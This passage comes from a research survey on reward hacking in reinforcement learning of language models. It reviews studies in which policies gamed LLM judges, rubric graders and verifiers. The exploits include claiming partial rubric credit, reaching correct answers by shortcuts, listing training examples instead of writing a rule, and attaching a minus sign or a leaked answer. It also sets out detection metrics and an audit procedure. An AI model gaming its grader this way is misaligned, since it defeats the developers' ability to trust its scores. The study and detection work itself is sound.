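Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not show the loss because a strict judge mainly changed which categories the policy abstained in, rather than how often it abstained. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the strict judges abstained on 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often after training with random rejections. The strict-judge policies abstained on more of these questions in the categories where the judge rejected most answers, and on fewer elsewhere.

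The category is also too small to affect an average much. The ordinary test set contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama could name, so refusing all of them would raise its abstention rate by about 1.5 points. In the experiment with the lenient judge's verdicts, policies that stopped answering questions in the category abstained on 6% of test questions, slightly less than the 8% for policies that kept answering them. Their average reward against the answer key did fall, from 74.1 to 71.4, but developers would have to break refusals down by question type to find which questions were responsible.

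A panel of judges didn't prevent the loss. When five judges at the strict setting decided by majority vote, Llama refused 95% of the former-state capitals and Qwen refused 85%, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. It isn't yet clear whether models also lose whole categories this way when answers are longer and open-ended. When Yue and Vance had two judges grade responses to harmless requests, the rejections didn't cluster by category, so they couldn't test the mechanism.

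### Full credit for part of a criterion

Rubric training produces exploits that use the correct answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

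Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If a policy gains credit for criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

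| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise when they trained against the weak medical judge.

The exploitation rate measures the share of new credits that are undeserved, not the judge's false-positive rate. This means it can rise because the policy has no criteria left that it can legitimately meet, even if the judge is no easier to fool. But other evidence does point to hacking. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

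Some of the undeserved credits under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of medical responses graded by experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 to their 79.7 to 80.9 on a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. One of their medical criteria requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). Each type of failure could occur with this criterion:

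- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The response states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but leaves out hemodilution.
- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The response mentions hemodilution, and the judge fills in the missing reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response discusses changes to the blood during pregnancy without making the required claim.

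Partial satisfaction of a criterion depends on the correct answer. If red cell mass had increased more than plasma volume, a correct rubric would require the opposite statement, and the same response should earn no credit. Partly meeting a criterion can also be real progress, in which case the judge's only error is giving too much credit.

In the published breakdown, at least 53% of the undeserved credits went to responses that met part of the criterion, and 21% went to responses that matched only its topic. This mix hardly changed during training and was similar for both judges, although the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits.

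Criteria that recur across many rubrics are easier to satisfy without the correct answer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that meets "well-organized" on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary. They trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy on a separate set of research questions. The scores Sonnet gave fell 21.5 points from their peak within 600 steps. When the researchers left a random half of the criteria out of the reward at each step, the scores fell 16.4 points. The smaller fall is consistent with the policy having relied on templates, but the researchers offer that explanation only as an intuition.

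### When the rubric itself rewards a worse response

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the medical policy before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

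The trained policy's responses were almost three times as long. When the panel judged them without the rubric, it rated them higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% checked for errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore meet more criteria by adding true statements and lose little for also adding false ones.

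The panel's preference for the untrained policy partly reflects its instructions. When grading without a rubric, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate response above a longer list with several errors. This standard is reasonable for medical advice but not neutral. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.02 on the main set. Its HealthBench score, which uses the physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

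### Right answers reached the wrong way

Some shortcuts produce the correct final answer, so checking against an answer key can't detect them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "solution hacking" for a correct answer that skips the reasoning a problem was meant to test. In one example, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled that the shape was a parabola and added a two-line justification. Its correct answer earned full credit.

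Ren and colleagues had a panel of language models look for such shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The share of correct answers the panel flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Among all solutions, right or wrong, it flagged 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On a separate set of textbook problems, it flagged 2.2%.

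They call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found in a sample. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered sound. If those error rates held everywhere, the panel would overestimate the rate of shortcuts wherever the true rate was below about 30%.

What counts as a shortcut is also debatable. In Ren and colleagues' main example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model takes the sixth root and tests the odd numbers nearby. A number has only one prime factorization, so finding primes that match the product proves the answer, but Ren and colleagues object that this method shows only that the primes match.

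They studied finished models and only conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages such shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from training, though its grader was a program instead of a judge. The model read descriptions of several trains, some labeled eastbound, and had to write a rule that explained the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The program checked only whether the rule reproduced the labels, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

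Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, changing only how its answers were checked. With the ordinary check, the model increasingly gave answers that worked only for the trains it was shown, such as lists of their names. The other check renamed the trains before applying the model's rule, so a list of the old names failed but a general rule still worked. With this check, the share of shortcut answers stayed close to zero.

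A list of names depends completely on the correct labels and would fail if they changed. The ordinary check was always right about the labels but tested only part of the task.

### What each exploit needs to know

The table groups exploits by the least information a policy needs to use them. In the last column, the question stays the same, including any opinion the user states.

| What the policy needs | Examples | Would the same response earn the reward if a different answer were correct? |
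|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Thought process:", the trigger word "python", self-praise, the layout in Su's run | Usually |
| The type of question | Refusing to name the capitals of former states | Yes |
| This question | Agreeing with the user, a memorized wrong answer, an outline of relevant topics, a fluent wrong solution | Usually, unless the judge works out or is shown the new answer |
| Part or all of the correct answer | A near miss, a half-met criterion, a guessed right answer, a list of the eastbound trains | No |

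Many exploits are therefore tailored to the question but work whatever the correct answer is. Only those in the last row depend on the correct answer, because the policy needs some of the truth to earn the reward.

Which row a behavior belongs in can depend on the grader. For example, lengthening an answer requires no knowledge if the grader rewards length alone, but requires knowing part of the correct answer if the grader checks for particular facts.

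Unlike a memorized answer, agreement with the user and fluent wrong solutions can also earn reward on questions the policy has never seen.

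## How can a score's sensitivity to the truth be measured?

The most direct test is to check a sample of graded responses against an answer key and compare the scores of the correct and wrong ones. Other tests change one thing at a time, such as the reference answer, the question or a fact in the response, and measure how much the score changes. These tests can show what the score depends on, but in each of them something else can look like sensitivity to the truth.

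### Comparing scores with a gold check

Suppose a tester samples 200 responses from a policy, and a gold check finds that 20 are correct. The grader's verdicts are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong | 54 | 126 | 180 |

The TPR is 18/20 = 90% and the FPR is 54/180 = 30%, so discrimination is 0.60.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the same correlation between acceptance and correctness that came up with Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking. It runs from −1 to 1, and testers can calculate it directly from the counts. With TP and FP for the numbers of correct and wrong responses accepted, and FN and TN for the numbers of correct and wrong responses rejected,

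MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

= (18 × 126 − 54 × 2) / √(72 × 20 × 180 × 128) = 0.375

The MCC is well below the discrimination because correct responses are rare, and only 18 of the 72 accepted responses are correct. If half of the policy's responses were correct and the grader's two rates stayed the same, the MCC would be 0.61. The MCC can therefore rise or fall during training just because the policy's accuracy has changed.

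Both measures need a verdict of accept or reject. For the numerical scores of a reward model, testers can use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold for acceptance moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct responses score 0.9 and 0.6 and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the correct response scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 0.83. A score that carries no information about correctness has an AUC of 0.5. For a grader that only accepts or rejects, the AUC is (1 + discrimination)/2, or 0.80 in the table.

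All three measures can mislead when the sample mixes easy and hard questions. A grader might give 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.3 to every answer to a hard one. If the policy is right more often on the easy questions, the AUC will be above 0.5. But the policy would learn nothing under GRPO, because all responses to a given question would get the same reward. Testers should therefore also compare right and wrong responses to the same question.

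The sample also needs enough correct and wrong responses. With only 20 correct responses, the discrimination of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.15. Ten times as many responses would cut it to about ±0.05. A very accurate policy gives few wrong responses, so the FPR is uncertain.

Even with a large sample, these figures can't show whether the grader checked the answer or rewarded a style that correct responses happen to share.

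### Giving the judge a wrong reference

When a judge has a reference answer, changing the reference should change its verdict. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. For each question, they paired the true answer with a false one and had GPT-4o write a response giving each answer. The judges then graded both responses twice, once with each answer as the reference. A judge that follows its instructions should accept a response exactly when it matches the reference.

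The table gives the percentage of responses accepted on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions. The false answers here were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Judge | True answer, true reference | True answer, false reference | False answer, true reference | False answer, matching false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 26.8 |
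| Qwen3-30B | 98.9 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.4 | 25.9 | 4.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.7 | 35.4 | 11.9 | 74.9 |

GPT-5 followed the reference almost every time. GPT-4o mostly accepted a response only when it agreed with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B often accepted true answers that contradicted the reference, and did so 77% of the time on SciQ, a set of science questions.

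The judges' own knowledge explains much of this. When the false reference was an answer the judge itself had given, the judge graded about as accurately as with the true reference.

Some of the false references were also absurd, such as one that named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. With more plausible false references, GPT-4o accepted 71% of matching responses instead of 27%. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy under random references from 37 to 23 points. Having it reason first increased that loss to 40 points, although it helped with plausible references.

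If a tester suspects an exploit, an unchanged verdict can therefore mean either that the response would pass with any reference or that the judge recognized a true answer and accepted it despite the reference. The tester can remove most of these true answers by using only responses that the gold check marks as wrong. A changed verdict is also ambiguous if, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, some judges compare the reference with their own solution. The tester can check for this by including responses that match the false reference, since a judge that follows the reference should accept them. Questions about recent events also help, since Lee and colleagues found smaller losses on fast-changing facts.

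### Removing or swapping the question

A tester can't replace the reference answer for a reference-free grader, but can hide the question or swap in a different one. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did both with reward models for mathematics. The table shows the average accuracy, across four test sets, of the solutions the reward models chose in best-of-n sampling.

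| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution and another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The Llama results are more informative because selection added 10.4 points there, but only 2.1 points for the Qwen policy. Without the question, selection with the reward model still added 7.4 points for Llama.

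Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and depend little on understanding the question. But a solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and states what it is trying to find, so a reward model can often check the arithmetic without seeing the question. The scores evidently still carried information about correctness, since the solutions the model chose were right more often than unselected ones.

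Pairing solutions with another problem's question made selection useless for the Llama policy. This shows that the score depends on whether the solution fits the question, but as with the altered sum 17 + 26, a reward model can detect a mismatch without being able to identify the right answer. Changing only the numbers in the question changed the rewards even more than substituting a different question did, especially on GSM8K.

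*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reward models for general use. The researchers replaced the prompts in two training datasets with other prompts chosen at random, then rescored the responses with QRM-Llama3-8B. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses stayed centered on its original value, so evidently much of the preference didn't come from the prompt.

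To measure this, they split the gap between two responses to a prompt x into two parts:

gap(x) = prompt-related gap(x) + prompt-free gap

The prompt-free gap is the number s for which

average over prompts of 1/(1 + e^−(gap(x) − s)) = 1/2

where prompts that are more likely to produce the two responses have more weight. Once s is subtracted, the reward model has no overall preference between the responses until it sees the prompt. For example, if the gap is 3, 2 and 1 under three equally weighted prompts, the prompt-free gap is 2. Under the first prompt, only 1 of the 3 points then depends on the prompt.

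The measure detects known biases. Mao and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which people had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs, and the prompt-free gap in favor of longer responses grew quickly during training. Giving priority to pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

However, a prompt-free preference can be a preference for the truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is a better response than "Lyon is the capital of France" to almost any prompt, and a good reward model should score it higher even without seeing the prompt. The split also assumes that the score is the sum of the two parts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part alone as a reward.

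### Comparing matched right and wrong answers

Another approach keeps the question and the style fixed and changes only whether the answer is right. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

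They built a benchmark of such pairs, and GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headers and other formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives a three-by-three table for each question. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the right answer scores higher, so it works like an AUC calculated within each question.

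The comparisons are called easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style, normal when the styles match, and hard when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Two of the reward models had opposite biases:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested but did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons. SOLAR did best when the right answer was the plainer one. The normal column best measures sensitivity to correctness, and the difference between the easy and hard columns shows how strongly style affects the score and in which direction.

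*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asks reward models to pick one right response out of four instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right ones, because a policy would otherwise learn to favor one right answer arbitrarily. Unlike RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 doesn't present each right and wrong answer in the same set of styles.

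These benchmarks need no responses from the policy, so they are easy to run before training. But without those responses, they can miss errors that the policy learns to make because the grader overlooks them.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how well policies trained against it perform. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested this with four reward models and policies trained against them with PPO. The correlation between accuracy on RM-Bench and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07), so this moderate correlation could be due to chance. For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21.

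Benchmark scores predict results better for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. With PPO, performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, even if the reward model scored highly. So the top-scoring reward model was not always the best one to train against.

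In *R-Align* (2026), LLM judges' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark had a correlation of 0.37 with the performance of policies trained with them. A score that also counted whether the judge's stated reasons were sound predicted performance much better. Accuracy may have predicted poorly partly because all the judges scored between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to predict from. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' performance in PPO and found rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.37. Those benchmarks measure individual users' preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about correctness.

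One reason for the weak link may be that training can make a rare flaw decisive, as it did with Egashira and colleagues' "python" grader.

### Changing the format and the wording

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned tests of this kind into a detector that runs during training. Like Su's reformatting test, it changes the layout of a response and grades it again. It also grades versions with different wording and the same layout. The detector makes five versions of each type and calculates

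format effect = original score − average score after changes of format

content effect = original score − average score after changes of wording

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect + ε)

where ε is a small constant. It flags the response if G is above a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 after comparing several values.

The name "content effect" is misleading. The changes of wording are paraphrases and extracts, and the researchers keep only those that preserve the meaning. These changes therefore don't affect whether an answer is correct, so the test doesn't measure whether the score responds to the truth. A grader that judged only correctness would give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. Its content effect would be zero, so even a tiny format effect could make G large.

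G can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for it. In their example of format exploitation, the format effect is +0.31 and the content effect is −0.12, so G = 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. In their example of real improvement, the effects are +0.08 and +0.15, so G is 0.35.

They tested the method on Llama 3 policies trained with two methods and two judges on four tasks, including summarization and refusing unsafe requests. Human raters labeled 1,200 cases and found gaming in 17.1%. The full system combines the stress test with a detector that tracks the correlation between judge scores and human ratings and another that looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. The paper reports 74.2% precision (the share of flagged cases that were gaming) and 78.6% recall (the share of gaming cases that were flagged), but these figures match the best of the eight combinations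 of task and judge. Another comparison in the paper gives the full system 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall on the 1,200 cases. Removing the stress test lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694.

The stress test alone caught 76% of the cases that depended on format. It caught only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of invented citations, because these still work when the layout changes. Tracking the score's correlation with human ratings caught 67 to 71% of these three types. But this method compares the score with a gold check and needs new human ratings as the policy changes, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the system needs no more human labels after an initial calibration.

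In runs with ten checkpoints, the system gave a warning a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline. The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in games and simulated control tasks. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for a combination of six detectors, so they are not evidence that the stress test works by itself.

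### Closing the loophole

If testers know the loophole, they can close it and see which responses lose their reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) labels a response a hack if it earns the reward while the loophole is open but not after it is closed.

In one of their mathematics experiments, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. A policy worked through a problem about arranging books, reached 115,200 and then added a minus sign. To label such responses, the researchers scored them again with a checker that accepted only the correct answer.

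In another experiment, the prompt leaked the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the policy then failed. If they had only removed the leak, they would have missed some hacks, because a policy that had copied the answer might still be able to solve the problem without it.

A response can lose its reward under this test even if its success depends on the correct answer. For example, copying a leaked answer works only if the leaked answer is correct, whereas a negative number would pass whatever the correct answer was.

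The test also needs a version of the grader or the prompt without the loophole, and a learned grader usually has no such version. Testers can approximate one by deleting a suspicious feature from the response and grading it again, or by using a stricter judge. Mahmoud and colleagues take the second approach. Their exploitation rate counts cases where a panel of stronger judges rejects credit that the grader gave.

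To detect loopholes that nobody has identified, Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut off the policy's reasoning at different points, make it answer, and plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept. A policy that uses a shortcut tends to earn the reward early. They call the area under this curve the AUC, but it is not the area under a ROC curve. The method assumes that the exploit takes less reasoning than the task, which may not be true of an elaborate wrong solution.

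### An audit for each checkpoint

The following audit combines these tests. It assumes that developers have a gold check for at least a sample of questions.

1. Before training, set aside questions of several types that the policy will not train on. Save the judge, its prompt, the code that reads its verdicts, and a set of the starting policy's responses.

2. At each checkpoint, sample several responses to every question and grade them with both the judge and the gold check. Keep the judge's full output and count the verdicts that the code can't read. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe debates between judges in which the code counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for response A. Because nobody had recorded how often this happened, they couldn't tell how much the debate itself had changed the results.

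3. Grade the starting policy's saved responses again. They haven't changed, so a shift in their average score beyond random variation must come from the judge or the code. If the judge compares pairs of responses, grade each pair in both orders. One of the stronger judges that Yang, Hou and Yang tested, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they reversed the order.

4. Calculate accuracy, TPR, FPR and discrimination, or the AUC if the grader gives numerical scores. Do this for the whole sample, within questions and for each question type, with margins of error. Count refusals by question type as well, to catch losses like that of the former-state capitals.

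5. Take the wrong responses that the judge accepted and grade them again after one change at a time. Useful changes include a plausible false reference, a different layout, and the removal of opening phrases or claims of correctness. When using a false reference, include some responses that match it.

6. Read a sample of the accepted wrong responses and look for features they share. Test each feature by removing it from responses that have it and adding it to wrong responses that the judge rejected.

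7. Grade the same responses with a judge that doesn't supply the reward, preferably one that makes different mistakes. Asking one judge several times adds little. In Yang, Hou and Yang's tests, taking a majority of five votes instead of a single verdict raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

8. Compare the results with those from earlier checkpoints question by question, using a statistical test for paired data. Some questions are much harder than others, and pairing prevents those differences from hiding a change in the policy or the grader.

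## Does measuring sensitivity separate hacking from genuine improvement?

Measuring sensitivity does not by itself separate hacking from genuine improvement. When discrimination falls during training, the grader has become worse at distinguishing the policy's right answers from its wrong ones, but this can happen because the policy has learned something. Accuracy can also rise when the reward carries no information about correctness. Separating hacking from improvement requires a gold check on new questions and control runs that repeat the training with a different reward.

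### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

The best-controlled evidence comes from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K. Eight judges supplied the reward, in 12 pairings of policy and judge. Each judge was given the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to answer "Yes" than "No". The judges stayed fixed, so any change in their verdicts came from changes in the policies' answers.

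On 200 held-out problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy did not detectably rise in any pair, and its largest average gain at any checkpoint was 3.7 points, about one standard error. The table shows seven of the pairs before and after training. Its false-positive rates come from answers to the training problems.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC before training | Accuracy | Answers accepted | False-positive rate |
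|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
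| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training. At that threshold, the Qwen2.5-7B judge started with a discrimination of 0.64 on the smaller policy's answers. By the end of training its FPR was 47%, so its discrimination was at most 0.53 even if it accepted every correct answer. The OLMo judge's discrimination fell from 0.37 to at most 0.01 by the same calculation.

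The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, the policy correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these to get 31 instead of 41.

A judge's AUC before training gave some warning of how much the policy would exploit it. Wang measures the depth of hacking by how far the FPR rose, as a share of how far it could have risen:

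depth = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, policies also exploited the larger judge less deeply. But AUC is an imprecise warning of depth. With the 1.5B policy, AUC was 0.70 for both Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B, yet depth reached 0.98 with Qwen and 0.80 with Llama. Wang also tried to predict the results for three new judges before seeing them. AUC ranked all three correctly, which a random guess would do one time in six.

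These judges had no special training for grading. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit, so the correlation may not hold for fine-tuned judges.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested a broader version of this idea, in which the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon the judge is fooled. In a comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy was fooled after about 26 steps, and the other after about 90. This contradicts the broader version, but 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of which judge was used. The experiment also hardly tested judges weaker than the policy, because the only judge smaller than its policy was about as good at the problems.

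### What the control runs add

Flat accuracy under a judge's reward could mean that the training recipe can't improve the policy with any reward. Wang therefore repeated the recipe with rewards from the answer key and tested the resulting policies on 500 held-out problems. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6). The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), which is not a detectable improvement.

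For the smaller policy, flat accuracy is no evidence against the judge, since training with true labels did not detectably help either. The same policy's drop to 2% with the OLMo judge is evidence against that judge, because true labels caused no similar drop. For the larger policy, the recipe raised accuracy with true labels but not with the judges. This is clear for the weaker judges but less certain for Qwen2.5-7B, because a measured change of zero on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Zhou's control with an answer key served the same purpose as these true-label runs.

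Wang also had to explain an apparent improvement during training. The policy's answers, which were sampled at random according to its own probabilities, became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairs. With the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, accuracy rose from 23% to 47%. The held-out test instead used greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most probable next token.

Wang tested policies from step 50 on the same held-out problems under both methods to find out whether the rise was real learning. The table shows the changes from before training, in percentage points.

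| Policy | Judge | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +12.9 | +0.4 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | +23.2 | +3.5 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | +14.7 | +2.6 |

None of the changes in greedy accuracy is distinguishable from zero. Most of the rise in sampled accuracy is sharpening: the policy's samples became more concentrated on the answers that were already most likely. Suppose a policy's most likely answer to a problem is correct and has a probability of 40%. If training raises that to 90%, sampled accuracy on the problem more than doubles, while the greedy answer stays the same. Policies trained on true labels also sharpened by step 50, so sharpening isn't a sign of hacking.

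Whether sharpening counts as improvement depends on how people use the policy. It gives more correct answers to someone who draws one sample per question, but almost no gain to someone who already used greedy decoding. The 1.5B policy trained with Qwen2.5-3B also learned a little, as its sampled accuracy rose from 12% to 22% on problems it got wrong with greedy decoding.

### How real learning can look like hacking

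A judge accepts some kinds of wrong answers more often than others. For example, it may catch careless errors and miss subtle ones. If a policy learns to avoid careless errors, most of its remaining errors are subtle, so the false positive rate (FPR) rises even though no error has become more convincing.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 300 contain careless errors, which the judge accepts 20% of the time, and 100 contain subtle errors, which it accepts 70% of the time. The FPR is

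(300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.7) / 400 = 130/400 = 32.5%

After real learning, only 30 careless and 90 subtle errors remain:

(30 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.7) / 120 = 69/120 = 57.5%

With the true positive rate fixed at 90%, discrimination falls from 0.575 to 0.325. The table compares this policy with one whose accuracy hasn't changed but whose errors have become more persuasive.

| | At the start | Real learning | More persuasive errors |
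|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| FPR | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Discrimination | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Pass rate | 67% | 86% | 77% |
| Pass rate minus accuracy | +7 points | −2 points | +17 points |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 81% | 92% | 70% |

Discrimination is identical in the last two columns, so it can't separate them. The correlation between acceptance and correctness doesn't help much either, since it falls from 0.60 to 0.31 in the policy that learned. The difference between pass rate and accuracy separates them in this example, but it can miss hacking in a policy that is also learning, because it can never exceed the share of wrong answers.

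The fall in discrimination still matters after real learning, because the judge now misses more than half of the policy's remaining errors. Its reward has therefore become a weaker guide to further improvement.

False alarms like this are realistic. Gupta and Joshi describe a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The study involved no reinforcement learning, so the strong models had not learned to exploit the judge. A developer who saw the same drop in the rejection rate between two checkpoints could easily mistake it for severe hacking.

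### Tracking the same problems

One remedy is to follow a fixed set of problems through training, as Wang did with 324 training problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. With the 0.5B policy and the Qwen2.5-7B judge, the depth of hacking on these problems rose from 0.12 in the first 50 steps to 0.37 in steps 101 to 150, and the final figure on all problems was also 0.37. With the Qwen2.5-3B judge, it rose from 0.49 to 0.83, compared with 0.82 on all problems. The judges accepted wrong answers to the same problems more often as training went on, so a changing mix of problems can't explain the rise in FPR.

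Even with a fixed set of problems, if the policy learns to solve some of them, its remaining wrong answers come from the harder ones. This matters little in Wang's experiment, where accuracy hardly rose. When accuracy does rise, testers should compare only the problems that the policy gets wrong at both checkpoints, as Wen and colleagues did in their study of human evaluators.

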